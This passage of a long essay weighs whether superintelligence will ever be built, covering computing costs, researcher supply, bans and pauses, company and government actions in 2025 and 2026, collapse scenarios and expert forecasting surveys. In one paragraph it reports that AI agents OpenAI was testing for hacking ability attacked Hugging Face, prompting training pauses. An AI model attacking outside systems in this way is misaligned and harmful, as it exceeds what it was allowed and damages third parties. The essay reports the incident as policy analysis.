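A loss of investment would sharply cut the yearly chance of reaching superintelligence, possibly within a few years. But computing would still get cheaper, so a later generation could train the same system for much less. If the amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing 1.4-fold a year, a system that cost $770 billion would cost about $27 billion ten years later. A lack of money would be a lasting barrier only if computing stopped getting cheaper while the required system was still unaffordable.

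### Researchers and the supply of ideas

80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, this increases *effective* compute 12-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to 1.5-fold and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

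But algorithms might not keep improving at that rate. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and other companies also expanded quickly. 80,000 Hours thinks that if the number of researchers has to double every one to three years, talented people will start to run short in the early 2030s. If 30,000 people now work on improving AI and that number has to double every two years, the field would need almost as many researchers in 36 years as there are people alive today. If growth in both computing power and staff slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

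Economists have found the same pattern across the economy. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared American research effort with the productivity growth that followed. Effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but each unit of research produced only about a fortieth as much growth. They found similar declines in the productivity of research on computer chips, farming and medicine. To keep growth steady, the country would have to double its research effort about every 13 years.

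Their model can be written as

growth rate of technology = α × S × A^(−β),

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 3 and technology starts out growing by 2% a year. With a constant number of researchers, technology doubles in about 117 years and never stops growing, although it takes over 16,000 years to grow tenfold. Ideas that get harder to find in this way slow progress down enormously, but they don't end it.

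A shrinking population could end this growth. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones showed that if population kept falling, technology could level off permanently. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year forever, all their future work would add up to only 100 years of research at the starting level. With the same β and starting growth rate, technology would never quite double.

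This is the clearest case of a resource limit that would be a lasting barrier, but it depends on the population shrinking forever. Birth rates could recover, or a larger share of people could become researchers, though that share can only grow so far.

AI could also do the research. It already speeds up some work at AI companies, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at once triples each year. If those systems could replace researchers, population size would no longer limit progress. Chips and electricity still would, but people can produce more of both even if the population is shrinking. Since the projected population decline wouldn't begin until the 2080s, it could block superintelligence only if AI still couldn't replace human researchers by then.

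## Whether people could decide not to build it

Even if chips, money and ideas never run short, people could refuse to build superintelligence. Some writers think commercial and military rivalry makes a lasting refusal impossible. Others point to technologies that people could have developed decades ago but mostly haven't.

### The case that refusal will fail

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes the broadest argument. Its "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. Neglecting a technology only delays it, because progress in other fields makes it easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

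Computing could follow this pattern. If the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 40% a year, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $12 million in 20 years and about $14,000 in 40. Governments could monitor the few companies able to spend $10 billion, but they couldn't easily monitor everyone able to spend $14,000.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues. A permanent refusal to build superintelligence would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that such a refusal will fail assumes the conclusion.

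Incentives give a reason to expect that a decision not to build superintelligence would fail. AI that could do most human work would be worth an enormous amount of money, and armies would want it too. Companies and states could end up building superintelligence without aiming at it, just by each trying to make something a little better than its rivals have. As ideas leak and hardware gets cheaper, more groups become able to build it. If five groups could build it, and each had an independent 1% chance a year of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 5%. With 500 such groups, it would be over 99%.

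Even if nobody wants to build a machine that might kill them, some group might still build superintelligence, because people disagree about how dangerous it would be. If many groups can build it, whether it gets built depends on the least worried group.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend technological determinism, the view that technology follows much the same course whatever people choose. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any obstacles people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. They predict full automation rather than superintelligence, but their reasoning would apply to both.

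Most of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is about inventions that several people made independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, professional armies and the number zero. Kelly (2010) had already suggested that if history ran again, the same inventions might appear in a very similar order.

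This is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones. A company therefore can't prevent superintelligence just by declining to build it. But Bell and Gray were both trying to succeed and nobody was trying to stop them, so their case doesn't show what would happen if everyone faced a ban. Lists of inventions also leave out whatever people chose not to invent. Isolated societies didn't always converge, either. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used carts. Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

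Barnett and colleagues also describe bans that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but couldn't contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but the restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

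These governments were all trying to stop the spread of something that already existed. A ban on building the first superintelligence might be easier to enforce, because there would be no existing design to smuggle. It would also be more fragile, because a single failure would end it.

### The case that restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people overestimate how strongly economic forces push technology forward. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have held back, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

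Progress can be slow even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

Grace also questions whether the incentive to build superintelligence exists. If it would probably destroy whoever built it, it has no value to its builders. She accepts that they might still build it by mistake, but they would have no underlying economic incentive to do so. Coordination also doesn't always need a treaty. Without any explicit agreement, countries have mostly avoided genetically modifying people, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

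Most of her examples are delays. The vaccine trials eventually resumed, and many countries still run nuclear power stations. These examples help her case for slowing AI down, but they give little support to the idea that people could block superintelligence forever.

Barnett and colleagues also answer the stronger cases. Countries can give up nuclear power, they argue, because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams also produce electricity. They think the real test is a technology that gives its owners quick, overwhelming advantages and has no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. Grace counts the limited spread of those weapons as an impressive success for coordination. Both descriptions fit the facts, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could afford them. A ban on superintelligence, however, would fail if even one country built it.

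### Human cloning and biological weapons

Whether a technology stays unbuilt probably depends on how much it costs to build, how easily others can detect an attempt, and how much military advantage it would bring.

| | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of trying | a small laboratory and many donated eggs | a large programme for a state, less for a crude attack | billions of dollars now, perhaps far less later |
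| Detection | hard unless someone announces it | hard, because vaccine makers use similar equipment | fairly easy while it takes huge data centres |
| Military value | almost none for decades | doubtful for a state with nuclear weapons | possibly decisive |
| Record | no confirmed birth | banned since 1975, with large secret violations | nobody has built it |

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell, in 1996. She was the only lamb to come from 277 eggs. Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible. It would be cheap by the standards of modern technology, and it could be kept secret because a cloned baby would look like any other. If secrecy and low cost were enough to defeat a ban, we would expect someone to have cloned a person by now.

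But hardly anyone has much to gain from cloning a person. A failure rate like Dolly's would mean many lost pregnancies, and infertile couples have better options. An army that cloned its best soldier would have to wait about 20 years for the clone to grow up, and the clone would have a different upbringing. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that cloning would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. Cloning shows that a taboo can hold when the reward for breaking it is small and slow to come, but the reward for building superintelligence could be huge and immediate.

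Biological weapons are a harder test, because states did want them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

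The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons for years, even though it already had thousands of nuclear warheads and germs are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that releases them. The world escaped the worst consequences because nobody used the Soviet weapons in a war. It might not be as lucky with a ban on superintelligence, which would fail as soon as a secret project succeeded.

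Superintelligence currently looks easier to control than biological weapons only in that it would be easier to detect. A biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and very few factories can make its chips. This advantage would last only as long as superintelligence needed that much hardware.

### How long a ban would last

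A ban that has the same chance of failing every year will fail eventually. If that chance is 2%, its probability of surviving t years is 0.98^t, which gives it even odds of lasting about 34 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century.

| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Years until the odds of survival drop to 50% | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
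| 2% | 34 | 13% | practically none |
| 1% | 69 | 37% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 2% at first, falling by a twentieth each year | never | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5% at first, rising by 3% of its value each year | 55 | 4% | practically none |

In the last row, the ban starts strong but gets harder to enforce. It is a quarter as likely to fail in its first year as the constant 2% ban, but less likely to last a century. Cheaper computing and better algorithms would also make a real ban harder to enforce over time.

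A ban could be a lasting barrier only if its yearly chance of failing kept falling quickly enough, as in the fourth row. That might happen if the taboo grew stronger over time, or if inspectors improved faster than the people trying to evade them. An international authority might control every advanced chip factory, or use a limited AI to watch for violations, as in Goertzel's "AI Nanny" proposal. But any authority able to enforce a ban forever would have enormous power over everyone else, so people would have good reason to oppose creating it.

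Governments might restore a broken ban before anyone built superintelligence. If each failure had only a 30% chance of leading to superintelligence first, a 2% yearly chance of failure would mean a 0.6% yearly chance of superintelligence, and the time until it had even odds of being built would rise from 34 years to about 115. The ban would still only delay superintelligence. Restoring it in time also becomes less likely as the years pass, because once the hardware is cheap, even a short lapse is long enough to build a superintelligent system.

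Inspectors would also need to know what was forbidden. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to check. But 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms now cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year. If that continued, the limit would have to fall 243-fold in five years to stay equally strict. A limit on ability wouldn't go out of date this way, but inspectors might only be able to measure a system's abilities after somebody had trained it.

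Many advocates of slowing AI down would be content with a delay. Grace criticises treating any pause that can't last forever as worthless. Even a ban with a 2% chance of ending each year would greatly change forecasts. If it began in 2027, it would have a 62% chance of lasting through 2050, so superintelligence could have at most a 38% chance of arriving by then, even if companies would otherwise have built it within a year. However, the ban would not reduce the chance that superintelligence eventually arrives.

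### Pauses, bills and accords in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Such a prohibition would be permanent only if those conditions were never met.

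American politicians have proposed both temporary and permanent bans. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop new data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In September Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, a new federal agency to enforce it, and a policy of seeking similar bans around the world. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

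The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would also forbid much of what other people call human-level AI. Gizmodo considers the bill a long shot under the current administration. Even if it passed, other countries could keep developing superintelligence unless they agreed to bans of their own.

AI companies have made and dropped commitments of their own. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened that promise, saying it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). We would expect this from the argument from incentives, because a company that might have stopped on its own won't stop while its rivals continue.

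OpenAI stopped some of its work after a serious accident. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that it was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that in September, after further incidents, the company stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Yet by 26 November it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

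That same September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage in an attack like the one on Hugging Face. He asked AI companies to let in outside evaluators, and democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress and seek coordination with China. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer.

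Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public on the same day. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Parekh also recalls that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, so a government can evidently interrupt a leading company's business quickly.

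Governments have mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. In late September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports outside checks on AI companies but isn't binding. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence. They would need something like that channel to enforce a joint ban, but neither country has proposed a ban.

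In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls for laws to slow AI down but describes stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in developing AI.

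Amodei wants laws that would let regulators block the training of models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to limits on computing power but suggests no specific thresholds. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. If a new generation normally took six months and a 90-day wait held up all the work, each generation would take about nine months, and a system four generations away would arrive in three years instead of two. The actual delay would be shorter, because the company could do other work during the wait.

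Anthropic has also acted without waiting for a law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller experiments continued. Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes that it also adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have considered the delay a serious cost.

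OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Such limits would not block superintelligence, since a system could be far more intelligent than people and still stay within them.

Critics want more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who wrote the superintelligence bill with Sanders, repeated his call for a ban the same night. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence to set a good example, it also gives other companies a reason to race.

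The events of 2026 are good evidence that people can change *when* superintelligence arrives. Companies stopped work that they had the money and hardware to continue, after accidents much smaller than the ones they fear. But the pauses lasted only weeks or months, and leaders said they didn't stop altogether mainly because somebody else would continue. No government has tried a determined worldwide ban, so this doesn't show that one would fail. A much worse accident might persuade governments to try one.

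### War and collapse

Civilization could also lose the ability to build superintelligence without anyone choosing to give it up. A nuclear war, a pandemic or another disaster might destroy the chip factories, the power grid and the universities. Human extinction would rule out superintelligence permanently, unless a superintelligence caused the extinction, but survivors of a lesser disaster might rebuild and try again to develop it.

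A smaller war could even make superintelligence arrive sooner. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years during the Second World War, with a budget it would hardly have approved in peacetime. Governments at war might spend as freely on AI and ignore any agreement to go slowly.

Regional collapses have usually been temporary. The Greeks lost the use of writing around 1200 BC, when the Bronze Age palaces fell, and regained it about four centuries later by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such neighbours to learn from. They might have libraries and already refined metal, but they would find much less coal and oil near the surface than the first industrial societies did.

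People would have plenty of time to build superintelligent AI. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, which is long enough to go from the first farms to modern computers 100,000 times. But time alone might not be enough. Bostrom notes that someone can believe technology is generally important and still think that, if history were rerun, there might have been only a slow trickle of inventions and no Industrial Revolution. Isolated societies independently developed farming, cities and armies, but industry began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, so their history doesn't settle whether a rerun would produce an Industrial Revolution.

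Suppose each industrial civilization has a chance s of building superintelligence before it collapses, and each collapse has a chance r of leading to another industrial civilization. Adding up the chances for the first civilization, the next one and so on gives

probability that anyone ever builds it = s / (1 − (1 − s)r).

If s is 50% and no civilization recovers from collapse, the probability that superintelligence is eventually built is 50%. It rises to 67% if half recover and to 91% if nine in ten do. Collapse is therefore a strong barrier only if recovery is unlikely or if later civilizations are much less likely than the first to build it.

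Later civilizations might be less willing to build superintelligent AI. If the survivors blamed AI for the disaster, they might ban it, and their descendants might keep the ban for centuries. But the descendants would probably also inherit records showing how far the earlier researchers had got. Once they were again able to build superintelligence, if there were a 2% chance each year that somebody broke the ban, it would have a 50% chance of lasting 34 years.

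## What expert surveys say about whether and when

Researchers have been surveying AI experts about human-level AI since the early 1970s. Most surveys ask when it will arrive and tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The answers therefore leave out wars, collapses and perhaps bans, which are defeaters in Chalmers's terms.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. In this survey, HLMI meant AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of HLMI. The table gives the median answers.

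| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
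| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The survey question defined superintelligence as AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. This definition is a little easier to meet than Bostrom's own, which covers virtually all domains. The median views among the most-cited researchers were a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2070 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. A researcher who held both views would give superintelligence at least a 45% chance by 2100.

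Respondents could also tick "never" instead of choosing the year by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. Two people (1.2%) ticked it for 10%, seven (4.1%) for 50%, and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. So about one person in six saw more than a 10% chance that nobody would ever build HLMI, even without a major disruption, but only about one in 24 thought this more likely than not.

Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages, which makes high-level machine intelligence look closer than respondents as a whole believed. When asked for the year by which it would be 90% likely, 28 people answered "never". Counting those answers as later than any date given would move the median from the 50th percentile of the given dates to about the 60th.

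Some respondents may not have thought hard about their answers. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But only 4.1% of respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, so most of the 17.8% either gave a year or skipped that question.

A far larger share of respondents answered "never" in a 2006 poll that Müller and Bostrom also describe. At a Dartmouth conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who answered said machines would never be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. But the share choosing "never" fell to 21% when the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate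 human thought, and to 14% when they asked the same about the brain's architecture.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. For example, someone who thinks machines can't have emotions could say that they will never simulate *every* aspect of human intelligence but still expect them to do most jobs.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Its definition of HLMI is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, because it requires unaided machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the first three surveys used almost identical questions, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

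| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the 2023 results, also gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when the halfway date for HLMI moved 12 years closer.

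AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after researchers had answered it, so the answers predate the rapid gains of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

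In 2016 the expected wait for HLMI was 45 years, and by the end of 2024 it was 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the two dates, and the other 19 came from researchers expecting HLMI to arrive earlier than they had before.

These surveys show little about whether experts think HLMI might never arrive, because of how Katja Grace's team combines the answers. In 2016 and 2023, the team fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. The probabilities in a gamma distribution always add up to 100% over time, so the curve can put HLMI thousands of years away but can't assign any probability to HLMI never arriving.

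### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of an April and May 2026 survey that treated whether AGI will arrive this century and when it will arrive as separate questions.

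The institute counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it also had to cost no more than five times as much as paying a person. The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then estimated the year, assuming this would happen.

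The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives a rough overall timeline of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
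| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A headline that gave 2050 as the experts' date for AGI would therefore be misleading. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). If the experts had kept the same dates but given only a 60% chance of AGI before 2100, the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2070s. If they had given less than a 50% chance, it would not reach 50% this century.

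These overall figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. For example, three experts might give AGI a 30%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 20% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 27%, 16% and 50%, with a median of 27%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact result if the experts who are most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, which seems plausible but may not be true of this panel.

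The remaining 20% includes AGI arriving after 2100 and AGI arriving without most panelists agreeing that it has, so it isn't the chance that AGI never arrives either.

Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. The two surveys used different tests for AGI, so the comparison is loose. But recent progress seems to have changed superforecasters' views about when AGI will arrive far more than their views about whether it will, since the chance they gave for 2050 roughly doubled in four years while the chance for 2100 rose by only five percentage points.

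On average, experts on the 2026 panel also gave a 24% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something like transformative AI by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The estimates are consistent because AI could transform society without meeting the institute's strict definition of AGI.

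### Forecasts of earlier milestones

Other forecasters give much earlier dates, often for easier milestones. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions, expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first "general" AI in October 2032. The first requires passing a fairly simple conversation test, doing well at school mathematics and learning a particular video game. The second also requires a robot to assemble a model car from instructions, so it depends on progress in robotics that superintelligence might not need.

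The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts dates for several milestones on the way to superintelligence. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

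The group has changed its forecasts several times. In December 2025 its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. An update in 2026 shortened the timelines slightly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The group may be right to revise its forecasts as new evidence arrives, but forecasts that move by years within twelve months are too unstable for anyone to rely on the exact year.

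thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks 2027 is a real possibility but not the most likely outcome. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns that forecasters are often talking about different milestones when they seem to disagree about dates.

In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their doubt, like LeCun's and Marcus's about language models, is about the route to AGI rather than AGI itself.

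Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a more recent poll, for which the publication Cybernews collected answers from 103 AI researchers in October 2026. AGI here meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 22% said it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. These shares add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of respondents thought AGI needed a breakthrough but also that it already existed or would within five years. Only four people (3.9%) said that nobody could build it.

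### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a question can move the answers by decades. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2042, but the same chance of doing every occupation only by 2098. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that earlier versions asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, before asking about all of them. Thinking about the hardest jobs might make full automation seem further away.

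Forecasts also depend on whether a question fixes the probability or the year. In the 2016 survey, people asked how long it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years. People asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the yearly chance of success were constant, a 30% chance within 40 years would mean a 50% chance within about 78 years, almost twice as long.

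*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticises another question that the institute asked its panel. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the critic considers even the slow scenario extremely aggressive. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported their answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone who was certain of moderate progress might still expect 20% of the panel to choose "rapid", and the report would then wrongly show that person as giving rapid progress a 20% chance.

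The AGI question has a milder version of this problem. It asks for the chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it exists, should answer 2050.

### Who answers

People who reply to these surveys may not be typical. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 42% of the replies came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees were unusually interested in building AGI and gave the earliest date for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

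To test whether enthusiasts were more likely to answer their survey, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and three then did. If there were such a bias, we would expect these late responders to give later dates than the others. The two from the most-cited group instead expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's median, but three people are far too few to settle the matter.

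Karnofsky suspected that most people answered such surveys off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. He worried that enthusiasts were more likely to reply, making the dates too early, but he also thought respondents might ignore how fast the field was growing, making them too late. He added that an average gives no extra weight to specialists in whichever approach eventually works.

Müller and Bostrom's results support that last concern. When they asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, cognitive science came first, chosen by 47.9% of respondents, and neural networks came fourth, with 39.6%. Neural networks have since produced most of the rapid progress in AI. The experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 therefore did poorly at predicting which approach would lead to progress, and that is a reason for caution about the dates they gave.

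### The record of past predictions

Experts have often expected human-level AI too soon. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had failed. A date about 20 years away is near enough to be exciting but far enough off that few people will remember the prediction if it fails.

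Always predicting that AI is 20 years away can be rational, though. If AI had a known, constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, there would always be a 50% chance of it arriving within about the next 20 years, however long people had already waited. But when the yearly chance is unknown, forecasters should lower their estimate of it after each year without AI and predict a longer wait, unless other evidence makes AI look easier to build.

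The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the old pattern well. The predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The last two figures are in or near Armstrong and Sotala's range, but researchers moved the predicted date earlier, whereas merely repeating "about 20 years" would have moved it later with each survey.

Not all early experts were too optimistic. In a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 1% chose 10 years and 17% chose 20 years, while 25% chose more than 50 years.

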